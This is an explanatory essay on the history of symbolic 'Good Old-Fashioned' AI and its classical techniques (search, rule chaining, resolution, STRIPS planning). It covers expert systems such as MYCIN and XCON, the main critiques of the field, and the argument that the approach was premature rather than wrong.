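# Could the symbolic AI of the 1960s to 1980s be revived with modern data and compute?

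## What was Good Old-Fashioned AI, and what would count as reviving it?

John McCarthy, a professor at Dartmouth College, coined the term "artificial intelligence" in his proposal for a workshop held there in the summer of 1956. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* recounts that he wanted to explore the idea that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. For about three decades, most of the field pursued this idea by writing down facts and rules in a formal notation, then writing programs that manipulated the notation to answer questions, prove theorems or plan actions. This approach is symbolic AI, also called Good Old-Fashioned AI, or GOFAI, since 1985. It lost its lead in the late 1980s, and most of what the public now calls AI learns from data instead. The idea may have been wrong,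 or it may have been too early, because the computers of 1975 had very little power and people write rules slowly.

The philosopher John Haugeland introduced the term "Good Old-Fashioned AI" in his book *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea* (1985). In *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006), he explained to Costas Pagondiotis that it named the first serious attempt to build machines with the general, flexible intelligence of ordinary people. The attempt assumed that intelligence consists of a large stock of factual knowledge about the world and an ability to reason from that knowledge to conclusions and decisions. He called it "old-fashioned" because many younger researchers were leaving for other approaches by the mid-1980s. Haugeland knew of no proof that the programme's problems were unsolvable in principle, but he judged it misguided rather than merely early, chiefly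 because it had so little to offer on perception and skilled action.

Haugeland defined GOFAI more narrowly than most people do now. In the book, he tied it to the theory that human thinking is computation, and he set aside expert systems (programs that apply many if-then rules, taken from human specialists, to a narrow field) because they made no claim about psychology. McCarthy objected in a draft *Review of John Haugland's Artificial Intelligence* (1987). He saw AI as a branch of computer science concerned with how a machine should decide what to do when information and computing resources are limited. Its only theory, in his view, was that computers can produce intelligent behaviour, whether or not brains work the same way. Current usage is closer to McCarthy's view. Margaret Boden's *GOFAI* (2014), for example, applies the label to classical, symbolic AI as a whole. A rule-based program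 that was excellent at diagnosing faults would therefore count as a success by McCarthy's standard, but it would be irrelevant under Haugeland's definition because it made no claim about the mind.

### The physical symbol system hypothesis

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon gave the boldest statement of the approach in their Turing Award lecture, published as *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976). The lecture defines a physical symbol system as a machine that contains symbols, which are physical patterns, arranged into larger structures called expressions, along with processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. The definition also requires designation and interpretation. An expression *designates* an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on it. The system can *interpret* an expression if the expression designates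 a process and the system can carry out that process. In a program that runs a kitchen, the pattern FREEZER designates the freezer if the program can use it to look up the freezer's temperature or switch the motor on. The program can interpret the pattern SWITCH-ON(FREEZER) if it can take that pattern and switch the freezer on.

Newell and Simon hypothesised that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Sufficient" meant that any large enough symbol system could be organised to show general intelligence. "Necessary" meant that any system with general intelligence, including a person, would turn out on analysis to be a symbol system. They treated both claims as empirical and allowed that the hypothesis could be false. Their evidence for sufficiency was twenty years of programs that played games, solved puzzles and scheduled work. Their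 evidence for necessity came from psychology, where symbol-manipulating programs had modelled how people solve problems while thinking aloud. They also counted the lack of a specific competing hypothesis as evidence, since the rival schools of psychology were too vague to build anything from. That argument was fair in 1976 but no longer holds, because trained neural networks are a specific alternative that works.

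How much this weakens the hypothesis depends on what counts as a symbol. Every neural network in use today runs on a digital computer, which stores it as zeros and ones. If those bits are symbols, then today's chatbots are physical symbol systems and Newell and Simon are automatically right. The encyclopedia article *Physical symbol system* cites David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau for the reply that, on this reading, the hypothesis amounts only to the claim that engineers can digitise intelligence, which almost nobody disputes. The hypothesis has content only if the symbols stand for identifiable things, such as a freezer or a pawn, as they did in the classical programs.

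The term GOFAI therefore leaves out a good deal of early research on thinking machines. It excludes the perceptron, a machine by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt in which 400 light sensors fed about 1,000 artificial neurons, and the neural-network research that followed. It also excludes control theory, which steers a system by continuous feedback as a thermostat does, and statistical methods that estimate probabilities from data. Boden also excludes evolutionary programming and some kinds of robotics. The border is blurry. Arthur Samuel's checkers program searched through explicit board positions in the classical manner but learned the numerical weights it used to score them, and Newell and Simon counted it among symbolic AI's few expert-level programs.

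### The classical techniques

The most general technique was search. In Newell and Simon's account, stating a problem means supplying a test that recognises a solution and a generator that produces candidates. If each step offers B choices and a solution lies D steps away, the tree of possibilities has about B to the power D branches. With ten choices a step, six steps give a million branches and twelve give a trillion. This growth is called the combinatorial explosion. Faster computers help less than one might expect, because in this example a machine a thousand times faster gets only three steps deeper in the same time. A heuristic, a rule of thumb that guides the search without guaranteeing the best result, can help more. One that safely discards two of every three choices would let the original machine search between eleven and twelve steps deep instead of six.

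Newell and Simon described two heuristics that the field had reinvented several times. Best-first search always continues from the position that looks closest to the goal. Means-ends analysis finds a difference between the present position and the goal, then chooses an action that reduces it. Their example was the equation AX + B = CX + D. A program could try numbers at random, but a better one uses the fact that the answer must have the form X = something. It subtracts the unwanted CX from both sides, then the unwanted B, then divides by (A − C), without ever branching. Chess programs of the time examined up to a million branches or more, while grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred. Newell and Simon concluded that even the biggest computers would not make up for a generator that lacked knowledge of the problem. They also thought, wrongly, that brute force was an unpromising approach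 to chess.

Search needs something to search through, and much of the knowledge in classical programs took the form of if-then rules. An invented example shows how these work. Suppose a program that looks after a kitchen holds four rules:

1. If the fridge light is dark and the radio is silent, then the kitchen has no power.
2. If the kitchen has no power, then the freezer is not cooling.
3. If the freezer is not cooling, then the ice cream will melt.
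4. If the kitchen has no power and the street lamps are lit, then a fuse has blown.

It also holds two facts, that the fridge light is dark and that the radio is silent. *Forward chaining* starts from the facts. The program searches the rules for one whose conditions match them, finds rule 1, and adds "the kitchen has no power" to its store. On the next pass that new fact satisfies rule 2, so the program adds "the freezer is not cooling", and then, by rule 3, "the ice cream will melt". Rule 4 stays half-matched because the store contains nothing about street lamps. A further pass adds nothing, so the program stops.

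*Backward chaining* starts from a question and works back to the facts. Suppose the question is whether the ice cream will melt. The program finds that it will if the freezer is not cooling (rule 3), that the freezer is not cooling if the kitchen has no power (rule 2), and that the kitchen has no power if the light is dark and the radio is silent (rule 1). Both of those facts are in the store, so the answer is yes, and the program never uses rule 4. If the question is whether a fuse has blown, the same procedure reaches a condition about the street lamps that it cannot settle, and a program of this type can then prompt the user for the answer. In either direction, the program can print the chain of rules behind its answer, so anyone who disagrees can see which rule to dispute.

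The program in this example will wrongly predict melted ice cream if the fridge bulb has burnt out and somebody has turned the radio off. A person would glance at the oven clock, but the program can do so only if its author thought of the clock and wrote a rule about it.

Chaining is a simple case of logical deduction, and more ambitious researchers wanted machines to handle deduction in general. First-order logic, the standard formal language for statements about objects and their relations, can express far more than if-then rules, including "every" and "some", but it was hard to get a machine to prove things in it. Logicians had designed their rules of inference so that a person could grasp each step at once, and earlier programs used the same rules. Robinson saw no need for a computer to share that limit, and in *A Machine-Oriented Logic Based on the Resolution Principle* (1965) he replaced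 the rules with a single larger step called resolution. It takes two statements of the form "this or that", one containing a claim and the other its denial, removes the claim and the denial, and joins whatever remains into one statement.

Proof by resolution works by contradiction. To show that the ice cream will melt, the program assumes that it will not. Rule 3 is equivalent to "the freezer is cooling, or the ice cream will melt", so resolving it with the assumption leaves "the freezer is cooling". Rule 2 is equivalent to "the kitchen has power, or the freezer is not cooling", so resolving again leaves "the kitchen has power". Resolving that with Rule 1 leaves "the fridge light is not dark, or the radio is not silent", and the two stored facts eliminate both alternatives. Nothing is left, which is a contradiction, so the assumption was false. The method also handles general statements.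 If a rule covers any room and a fact concerns the kitchen, the program substitutes "kitchen" for "any room" in the same step.

Robinson proved that resolution is complete, meaning that if a set of statements contains a contradiction, the procedure will eventually find it. The proof puts no useful limit on how long that takes. Robinson conceded that the procedure was quite inefficient when applied in the most direct way, and much of the work that followed went into deciding which pairs of statements to resolve first, which is again heuristic search.

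Other researchers cared less about proof than about how to organise knowledge. In a semantic network, each concept is a point and each relation is a labelled link between points. A chest freezer *is a* freezer, a freezer *is an* appliance, and an appliance *needs* electricity. A program that follows the links can infer that a chest freezer needs electricity, although nobody entered that fact. In 1974, Marvin Minsky of MIT proposed frames, which are records describing a typical thing or situation using named slots, many with default values. A kitchen frame might have defaults of one fridge and one sink, which hold until something in the input contradicts them. Defaults are convenient and people seem to rely on them constantly, but they fit badly with ordinary logic, in which a new fact can never cancel an old conclusion. Much of the theoretical work of the 1980s was on reconciling the two.

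Planning brought several of these techniques together. Green (1969), in *The Application of Theorem Proving to Question-Answering Systems*, expressed facts in first-order logic and used a resolution prover to draw answers from them. The same method could produce plans. The prover would show that a state exists in which, for example, the box is at place b, and the plan could be read off the proof. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, found two faults with this approach when designing a planner for a robot. A single proof search handled two unrelated tasks, exploring possible futures and checking what held in each, which made it very inefficient. Worse, the logic required a separate statement for everything an action left unchanged. When a robot crosses a room, the boxes stay where they are, and Green's system needed statements saying so. Ten actions and fifty relations might require as many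 as five hundred such statements. This is the *frame problem*, which is unrelated to Minsky's frames.

Their remedy was to give each action in STRIPS a name, a precondition, a list of facts to delete and a list of facts to add, and to treat everything on neither list as unchanged. Say the robot is at a, a box is at c, and the goal is a box at b. The planner finds the difference between the goal and the present state and looks for an action that reduces it, which is called means-ends analysis. Pushing the box from c to b would do, but its precondition is that the robot is at c. So the planner takes "robot at c" as a new goal and finds that going from a to c achieves it. Applying that action deletes "robot at a" and adds "robot at c". The push is now possible, and it moves both robot and box to b. The plan is to go from a to c and push the box from c to b. Fikes and Nilsson later wrote that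 planning research concentrated on this formulation for many years, often using the STRIPS representation.

### How a neural network differs

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections with numerical weights, and training gradually adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match the examples. To build a neural version of the kitchen program, an engineer would collect thousands of records of kitchens, some with melted ice cream and some without, and train a network on them. The network might well predict better than the four rules, and might learn to use the oven clock without anyone mentioning it. But it would contain no statement like "if the kitchen has no power". Whatever it had learned about power cuts would be spread over many weights, which it would also use for everything else it does.

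McCarthy illustrated this limitation with checkers. A single king can pin two enemy men against the edge of the board, and the player who allows it may lose some thirty moves later, too far ahead for Samuel's program to search. Its learned weights did not capture the danger either, yet a human beginner learns the trick from one sentence in a book. McCarthy wanted a program that people could tell things to without knowing how it worked inside. In his *Review of John Haugland's Artificial Intelligence*, he compared the alternative to "education by brain surgery". People can now tell language models things in plain English, but developers still cannot correct a single belief inside one as easily as they could delete a rule from a symbolic program.

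### Four things "revival" can mean

In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, asked its members whether neural networks alone would reach human-level intelligence. A large majority said no, and most thought a lot of symbolic AI would be needed, according to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*. Models have improved greatly since then, and some members may have changed their minds. It is also unclear what they were agreeing to, because people mean at least four different things by a return to symbolic AI.

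The most literal revival would run the old methods on new hardware, with people still writing the rules or stating the problem. Newell and Simon gave this idea some support by naming computing power as one of two resources that would set the pace of the field. To test it, researchers have to separate the gains due to hardware from those due to better algorithms, ideally by running an old program on a new machine and a new program on an old one. They also have to use the tasks on which the classical programme got stuck. Chess and timetabling have exact rules and a clear test of success, so even a spectacular result there is little evidence of whether faster chips would have helped a program understand a children's story.

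Newell and Simon thought the other resource on their list, the number of talented young computer scientists, was probably the more important. Machine-written knowledge might relieve a shortage of them. The rules and facts look much as they did in 1980, but a language model or a coding agent (a language model that writes, runs and revises programs by itself) produces them. To count as a revival, the rule base would have to stay accurate and consistent as it grows, at a cost no human team could match. Generating a hundred thousand plausible rules is not enough, as the ice cream example shows. A language model that knows enough to write the rules might also be able to solve the problem directly, so the rules need some advantage over it. They might be cheaper to run, easier to check, or more dependable over many cases.

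Hybrids, usually called neurosymbolic systems, combine a neural network with explicit rules, search or logic. Many exist and some perform very well, but how much the symbolic part contributes is an open question. The obvious test is an ablation, which means removing the symbolic part, measuring how far performance falls, then doing the same with the network. One such test is not enough, because the networks keep improving. A solver that doubled the score of a 2023 language model may add nothing to a 2026 model. If that happens repeatedly, the symbolic part was only compensating for weaknesses in the earlier networks.

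The last possibility is that training might lead a neural network to build something like symbols within itself, without anyone writing a symbolic program. Some of its internal states would stand for particular things, and the network would combine them according to rules. High scores cannot establish this, since a network could get them in some other way. Researchers have to find the candidate symbol in the network's internal activity, alter it, and see whether the behaviour changes as it should. For example, if they swap the state that stands for "freezer" for the one that stands for "oven", the network should then reason about ovens. Newell and Simon's notion of designation is a reasonable standard for such a test. A positive result would support their hypothesis that intelligence requires symbols, but it would not support having people write the symbols by hand, which is what most researchers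 did from the 1960s to the 1980s.

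## Why did the classical programme stall?

The classical programme slowed partly because the field lacked computing power and people to write the rules. It also made mistaken assumptions about knowledge and reasoning that would have caused trouble even on faster computers.

### Combinatorial explosion

In chess, for example, a player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so looking four moves ahead, two by each side, means examining 35⁴ positions, or about 1.5 million. Looking six moves ahead means examining 1.8 billion, and eight means 2.3 trillion. At a thousand positions a second, a program would take 25 minutes to search four moves ahead, three weeks to search six and 71 years to search eight.

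Alpha-beta pruning, which researchers worked out in the 1950s and 1960s, cuts these times sharply by dropping a move as soon as it finds one reply that refutes it. It always reaches the same answer as the full search. If it tries the best moves first, it finishes the eight-move search after about 3 million positions, which takes 50 minutes at the same speed. For chess, then, the explosion was mostly a problem of too little computing power and too few good algorithms, and both improved. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

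Open-ended reasoning is harder, because the number of choices grows with the number of facts the program stores. Suppose a program searches for any three facts that together support some conclusion. A thousand facts contain about 170 million sets of three, and a million facts contain a billion times as many. Adding facts therefore makes such a program slower, whereas people usually get faster as they learn a subject.

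In 1973, Britain's Science Research Council published *Artificial Intelligence*, a damaging review of the field by the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill. The council was receiving more and more AI grant applications and wanted an outsider's opinion, so Lighthill spent two months reading and talking to researchers. He found respectable work in automation and in computer models of the brain and behaviour, but much less in the general research on robots and problem solving that was meant to connect them. He blamed the disappointments mainly on the combinatorial explosion, which he thought quickly cancelled any gain in theorem proving from faster computers. He wrote that programs succeeded only when programmers put in a great deal of detailed human knowledge of the problem. His best example was DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of molecules from mass-spectrometer readings.

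Lighthill made a partial exception for Terry Winograd's program at MIT, which could discuss blocks on an imaginary table in ordinary English and rearrange them. But he noted that a large computer had barely managed a slow conversation about a few blocks, and he expected the combinatorial explosion to stop anyone extending the method to a much wider subject. The introduction to an archived edition of the *Lighthill Report* describes a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade.

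In his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy replied to Lighthill that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and that heuristics existed to reduce it. Lighthill was disappointed that programs needed so much knowledge, but McCarthy saw representing knowledge in a machine as the research problem itself. He conceded that some people had briefly been too optimistic about general-purpose heuristics, and that the inventors of general formalisms had published predictions that failed. He also lost a £250 bet that chess programs would improve greatly by 1978.

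Lighthill reported a general view that no highly general system able to learn and to handle a large knowledge base would appear in the twentieth century, and none did. But he refused to speculate beyond 2000, so his report doesn't show that the same methods would fail on the computers of 2026.

### The price of an expressive language

Some of the difficulty is mathematical, and hardware cannot remove it. In *The Tractability of Subsumption in Frame-Based Description Languages*, Brachman and Levesque (1984) studied a small language of the kind frame systems used to describe types of things. The basic question is whether one description *subsumes* another, meaning that everything that fits the second must also fit the first. For example, "a person each of whose children is a doctor" subsumes "a person each of whose children is rich, and each of whose rich children is a doctor".

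Brachman and Levesque compared two versions of the language. The smaller one can express "children" but not "rich children". To test subsumption in the smaller language, a program can take each part of the general description and look for a single part of the specific one that guarantees it. The work grows with the square of the length, so descriptions a hundred terms long need roughly ten thousand steps.

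The larger version adds one operator, which restricts a relation to certain cases, as in "children who are rich". The program can then no longer match part against part, because two parts can together imply something that neither implies alone. For example, "each child is rich" and "each rich child is a doctor" together imply that each child is a doctor. Brachman and Levesque proved that, with this operator, any question of whether one statement of propositional logic implies another can be translated into a question about two descriptions. That makes the problem co-NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. A hundred true-or-false statements have about 10³⁰ combinations of truth values.

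They called this sudden jump a "computational cliff" and warned designers not to trust their intuitions about where it occurs. Two additions that look more likely to cause such a jump, "at least three children" and "children's children", keep reasoning in the smaller language tractable. Nebel (1988) went further, concluding that this sort of reasoning is intractable in any non-trivial description language.

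One response from within the classical camp was to use a weaker logic. In *A Four-Valued Semantics for Frame-Based Description Languages*, Patel-Schneider (1986) proposed one that recognises fewer subsumptions, which keeps the language expressive and the reasoning fast but misses some conclusions that do follow. Other researchers kept the full logic and looked for algorithms that work well on the cases people meet in practice, and modern solvers have made much progress with that approach.

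These theorems count less against symbolic AI than they first appear to, because people and neural networks can't reliably answer the worst cases quickly either. The mistake was to demand a program that always finds every valid conclusion, when a person settles for the ones that come to mind. Still, the practical effect in the 1980s was severe. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, judged that systems reasoning from first principles were usually too slow for large real-world problems, because they took such small steps. Companies instead bought more modest systems that replaced most of the reasoning with a specialist's own shortcuts.

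### MYCIN

MYCIN was the best-known program of that type. Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford built it in the 1970s to diagnose meningitis and blood infections and recommend antibiotics. It had about 500 rules, according to *Application of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Oncology*. It worked backwards from the question of which organism was responsible, prompting the doctor for anything it could not infer. One rule was roughly: if the organism is gram-positive, round, and grows in chains, then there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that it is a streptococcus.

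The 0.7 is a *certainty factor*, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Lacher, in *Stanford Certainty factor Algebra*, gives the basic arithmetic. Several conditions joined by "and" are only as certain as the least certain of them, and the program multiplies that figure by the rule's own factor. Suppose the laboratory is sure of the stain (1.0), nearly sure of the shape (0.9) and a little less sure of the chains (0.8). The conditions together score 0.8, so streptococcus scores 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If another rule supports streptococcus at 0.4, MYCIN closes 40 per cent of the gap that remains between 0.56 and certainty:

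0.56 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.56) = 0.74

*The Certainty Factor Model* recounts that Shortliffe and his colleague Bruce Buchanan invented this scheme because many AI researchers of the time thought probability theory impractical. They had some reason to, since twenty yes-or-no symptoms have over a million combinations, and no doctor can estimate a probability for each. But the scheme can count the same evidence twice, as MYCIN does if both rules in the example depend, a few steps back, on the same doubtful laboratory report. Support also weakens over long chains of rules. After five rules in a row with a factor of 0.8, a fact that was certain at the start supports the conclusion at only 0.33.

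Shortliffe and David Heckerman later set out the limits of certainty factors in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*. They recommended belief networks instead, which are diagrams of what influences what, with proper probabilities attached. The designer needs to estimate probabilities only for direct influences, so the number of estimates stays manageable. Certainty factors were a mistaken idea, but belief networks are just as explicit and readable as the rules were.

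MYCIN nevertheless performed well. Victor Yu and colleagues took ten cases of meningitis and collected ten prescriptions for each: one from MYCIN, five from Stanford's infectious-disease faculty, one each from a research fellow, a resident and a medical student, and the treatment the patient had received. Eight outside specialists rated all the prescriptions without knowing their source, and *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* analyses the resulting 800 ratings. The raters found MYCIN's choice acceptable 65 per cent of the time, while the five faculty members scored between 42.5 and 62.5 per cent. MYCIN beat the best of them by only two ratings out of eighty, on ten cases, so it is fair to say that it matched the faculty. The faculty's low scores also show how often experts disagree about the right answer.

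Hospitals never adopted it. *eHealth and mHealth in Antimicrobial Stewardship to Reduce Mortality* attributes this to the time doctors needed to type in the data, the lack of personal computers, and ethical concerns. Better hardware would have removed at least the first two obstacles.

More computing power would not have made MYCIN less brittle. McCarthy's 1984 paper *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* describes what happened when a user entered the case of a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines. The program recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die first from loss of fluid, which none of the rules covered. A doctor knows that the aim is to keep the patient alive. MYCIN represented organisms and drugs but not whether patients live or die, so it could not detect that a case fell outside its rules.

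### XCON and the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck

The most successful commercial expert system avoided this trouble because it covered only one company's parts list. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) sold its VAX computers in thousands of possible combinations, and customers often ordered parts that would not work together or left out parts they needed. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote a program, first called R1 and then XCON, that corrected each order and drew diagrams of how the components fitted into the cabinets. A typical system had about 90 components. McDermott explained in *R1* (1981) that the program contained enough knowledge about configuration to recognise what to do at each step, so it needed little search and avoided combinatorial explosion.

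By the later 1980s XCON was configuring almost every computer DEC sold and saving the company $25 million a year, according to Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*. But it was hard to keep correct. *R1 And Beyond*, Polit's account from inside DEC, reports that the university delivered about 750 rules in 1980. DEC's engineers, most of whom had never worked in AI, took about a year and a lot of help to learn to maintain them, and by then there were 1,000. A few years later there were 2,500. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of any expert system, and DEC ended up putting its maintainers through a fourteen-week course and then a nine-month apprenticeship.

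XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, put the size of its rule base at 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year. That is some 3,100 changes a year, or twelve every working day. Part of the difficulty was that rules interact, since one rule can add a fact that sets off another. While the rule base grew about eightfold, the number of pairs of rules that might interfere grew nearly seventyfold, from about 280,000 to 19 million. Most of those pairs don't interact, but the maintainers have to know which ones do. DEC responded by designing a new language, RIME, and starting to rewrite the whole system in it.

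Researchers called this problem the *knowledge-acquisition bottleneck*. Developers have to get knowledge from experts, who may disagree or be unable to explain what they do, then turn it into rules and keep those rules consistent as the world changes. XCON was a favourable case because the facts were in catalogues, DEC itself decided when they changed, and it was usually clear whether a configuration worked. Very little everyday knowledge is like that. *Why Did GOFAI become Gone AI?* (2025) gives the example of seeing a kettle on the boil and the milk out, and expecting tea. People have countless small expectations like this and never write them down. The writer, a former AI researcher, came to believe that brittleness mattered less than the fact that no group of people could type in enough knowledge about the world to matter. Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand, set out to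 test that over several decades.

This was a shortage of labour and, in a sense, of data, because nobody had found a way to extract such knowledge from text automatically. It does not show that rules were the wrong way to represent the knowledge once acquired.

### The bust

By 1985, companies were investing around $1 billion a year in expert systems, according to *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026). Several start-ups sold "shells", which were expert systems with reasoning machinery but no knowledge. Customers did not want them, because adding the knowledge was the expensive part. Other start-ups sold workstations designed to run Lisp, the language used in most AI research, until ordinary workstations from companies such as Sun overtook them and cost much less.

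The collapse of the Lisp machine is good evidence that a lack of computing power was not the main problem with expert systems. Computing got cheaper and faster, but enthusiasm for the systems collapsed anyway. Senator argues that buyers had discovered the systems were brittle, handled uncertain information badly, could not learn, and were expensive to maintain. Many also automated too small a part of the job to matter. Diagnosis, for example, takes up only a small part of a doctor's day. Some of the technology survived in ordinary software, as when database companies built rule processing into their products.

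### The frame and qualification problems

Researchers had meanwhile run into a theoretical problem. The frame problem, the need to state everything an action leaves unchanged, had led Nilsson and Fikes to assume in STRIPS that whatever an action does not list stays the same. This assumption fails when an action's effects have further effects. If a lamp is standing on a box, pushing the box also moves the lamp, but the description of the push action may not include that.

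Raymond Reiter published a solution within logic itself in 1991. He wrote one statement for each relation, listing everything that can change it, and one for each action, giving its preconditions. Ten actions and fifty relations then need about sixty statements, whereas Green's method, with one for each combination of action and relation, might have needed five hundred.

The *qualification problem* is that no one can list all the preconditions for an expected result. A freezer with power will cool, unless the door is open, the motor has failed, the coolant has leaked, or somebody has set the dial to zero. McCarthy's example was a car that will not start because there is a potato in the exhaust pipe. A program that had to rule out every such exception before acting would never act.

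The classical answer was *non-monotonic logic*, in which a new fact can cancel an old conclusion. McCarthy, Reiter, and Drew McDermott with Jon Doyle all published versions in 1980. In each, the program can conclude that the freezer is cooling as long as its stored facts don't imply that something is wrong. If the fact that the door is open is added, the program withdraws the conclusion. This is much closer to how people reason, but it takes a lot of computation. The program has to establish that no exception follows from its stored facts, and in full first-order logic no procedure can always do so.

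The logic also gave strange answers. In 1986 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott (not the John McDermott of XCON) considered a story in which somebody loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at a man called Fred. The logic assumes that as little as possible changes. On the intended reading, the gun stays loaded and Fred dies. But the logic equally allows a reading in which the gun unloads itself during the wait and Fred lives. Both readings involve the same number of changes, so the logic had no ground for preferring the sensible one. Researchers later found several ways to get the right answer for this example.

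Logicians largely solved the technical version of the frame problem. The broader version is how a program can find the few facts that matter now without first checking everything else it knows. The philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined a robot that has to get its battery out of a room with a bomb in it. The bomb goes off while the robot is still proving that removing the battery will not change the colour of the walls. This is another case of combinatorial explosion, and neither Reiter's solution nor a faster processor removes it.

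### Symbol grounding and perception

The psychologist Stevan Harnad raised a different objection in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). Suppose somebody tries to learn Chinese as a first language using only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each definition leads to more Chinese words, so the learner never finds out what any of them mean. Harnad thought a purely symbolic program was in that position. It might store FREEZER *is an* APPLIANCE and APPLIANCE *needs* ELECTRICITY, but any meaning these have comes from the person reading them.

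Newell and Simon's definition of designation already answers Harnad's symbol-grounding objection for symbols wired to sensors and switches, but few classical programs had such symbols. The others still needed a way to get from a camera image to a symbol such as FREEZER. Harnad suggested that neural networks could learn to do this and pass their categories to a symbolic system, which would make his objection an argument for hybrid systems.

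The classical programme did worst at perception. Lighthill was struck by how much computer time researchers needed just to tell a few differently shaped objects apart against a plain background. He considered handwriting recognition completely out of reach. McCarthy replied that conventional engineering worked only where engineers had already simplified the world. An automatic landing system can follow radio signals to a clear runway, but a machine landing on a dirt strip with cows on it needs to see.

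People recognise a cow without knowing how they do it, so interviewing them will not turn the skill into rules. Neural networks learned to do it from labelled photographs once there were enough photographs and computing power, with the breakthrough coming in 2012. Progress in perception therefore seems to have required more data and compute, but also a different method from the classical one.

### Can rules capture what people do?

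In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing anticipated the deepest objection, which he called the argument from informality of behaviour. According to this argument, people cannot be machines because machines follow rules, and no set of rules can tell a person what to do in every circumstance. For example, the rules to stop at a red light and go at a green one conflict if a fault makes both appear together. Turing replied that the argument confuses rules of conduct, which people consciously follow, with laws of behaviour, which describe what their bodies do whether they know it or not. A driver's brain could obey such laws even if there is no complete rulebook for drivers.

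The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus accepted much of this and still thought the classical programme would fail. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that researchers had assumed without evidence that they could formalise whatever people know. Any rule needs judgement about when it applies. If that judgement is another rule, it needs judgement in turn, so the chain must end in a skill that is not a rule. *Mind over Machine* (1986), written with his brother Stuart, describes learners who start by following rules and rely on them less as they improve. An expert driver or chess player sees what the situation calls for. An interviewer who presses such an expert for rules will get the ones the expert used as a beginner.

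The classical side had a decent reply. Simon and William Chase had estimated in 1973 that a chess master recognises tens of thousands of familiar patterns, and a rule can represent this recognition by using a pattern as its condition. XCON worked this way, recognising the next step instead of searching for it. MYCIN's ratings also count against the claim that interviews get only beginners' rules, at least in a narrow field. But XCON's patterns were combinations of named parts, and a chess position is made of named pieces. Dreyfus's case is much stronger for skills whose elements have no names, such as reading a face or judging whether a remark was a joke. Turing's distinction explains why this need not be a problem for AI as a whole. A neural network obeys exact mathematical laws, but it can learn these skills without anyone stating a rule of conduct.

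Drew McDermott, who had helped create non-monotonic logic, gave up on the *logicist* project in *A Critique of Pure Reason* (1987). The plan, which McCarthy had championed, was to write down what everybody knows as statements in logic first, and to worry later about programs that would use them. McDermott argued that this makes sense only if most everyday thinking is deduction, because only then does the logic determine what follows from the statements. But most everyday thinking is not deduction. Someone who finds the fridge light dark and the radio silent infers a power cut because that is the best explanation, though a burnt-out bulb remains possible. Non-monotonic logic was supposed to cover such cases, but in practice, as with Fred and the gun, researchers had to decide which conclusion they wanted and then adjust the logic until it gave that result. McDermott concluded that nobody could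 write down the knowledge properly without also writing the program that would use it.

Nilsson replied for the logicists in *Logic and Artificial Intelligence* (1991), arguing that logic gives a knowledge base a clear meaning independent of any one program, which is valuable even if the program reasons by other means. This defends logic as a notation but gives up the hope that good statements would largely determine how to reason with them. McDermott had abandoned logic as the starting point but had kept symbols, since the programs he wanted people to write would also have been symbolic.

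## What is the case that symbolic AI was premature rather than wrong?

Despite criticisms like Drew McDermott's, a number of researchers still think the classical programme failed for want of something that nobody could have supplied in 1985. They disagree about what was missing, but their arguments have the same form:

1. The classical programme stalled because it lacked some resource.
2. A program built from explicit symbols could make good use of that resource.
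3. The resource is now available.
4. Therefore a new programme of the same kind would get much further than the old one did.

Even if the history in step 1 is right, the programme may have lacked several things, so supplying one would change little. A faster computer would not have improved MYCIN's advice for the cholera patient. A rival method may also make better use of the same resource, so that symbolic AI would improve and still be a poor choice. Richard Sutton, the argument's best-known opponent, relies on this second possibility.

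### What was missing

The most prominent defenders of symbolic AI today don't base their case on faster computers, though a lack of computing power is the simplest explanation for why it might have been premature. Two of them are Vaishak Belle, a computer scientist at the University of Edinburgh, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of relying on neural networks alone. Their paper *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (2026) describes three obstacles to AI based purely on logic. Nobody can write down everything relevant to most applications, and few statements about the world hold without exception. A program also needs to use images, sounds and statistical patterns, which are too large for logic to handle directly. A black-and-white picture of only 16 by 16 pixels can take 2²⁵⁶ forms, or about 10⁷⁷. Each extra pixel doubles that number, so a computer twice as fast can handle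 only one more pixel.

Hector Levesque, who with Ronald Brachman proved in 1984 how easily reasoning becomes intractable, puts more weight on knowledge. In *On Our Best Behaviour*, a 2013 lecture, he proposed a way to acquire it with less effort. Researchers would write by hand a knowledge base just large enough for a program to understand simple sentences, and the program would learn enough from those sentences to read harder ones. In *Common Sense, the Turing Test, and the Quest for Real AI* (2017), he defended GOFAI by name as a theory of how knowledge produces intelligent behaviour. He and Brachman made the case again in *Machines Like Us*. In a review of that book, Kautz suggests that AI might become more trustworthy if systems had explicit, validated representations of what they know and what they don't.

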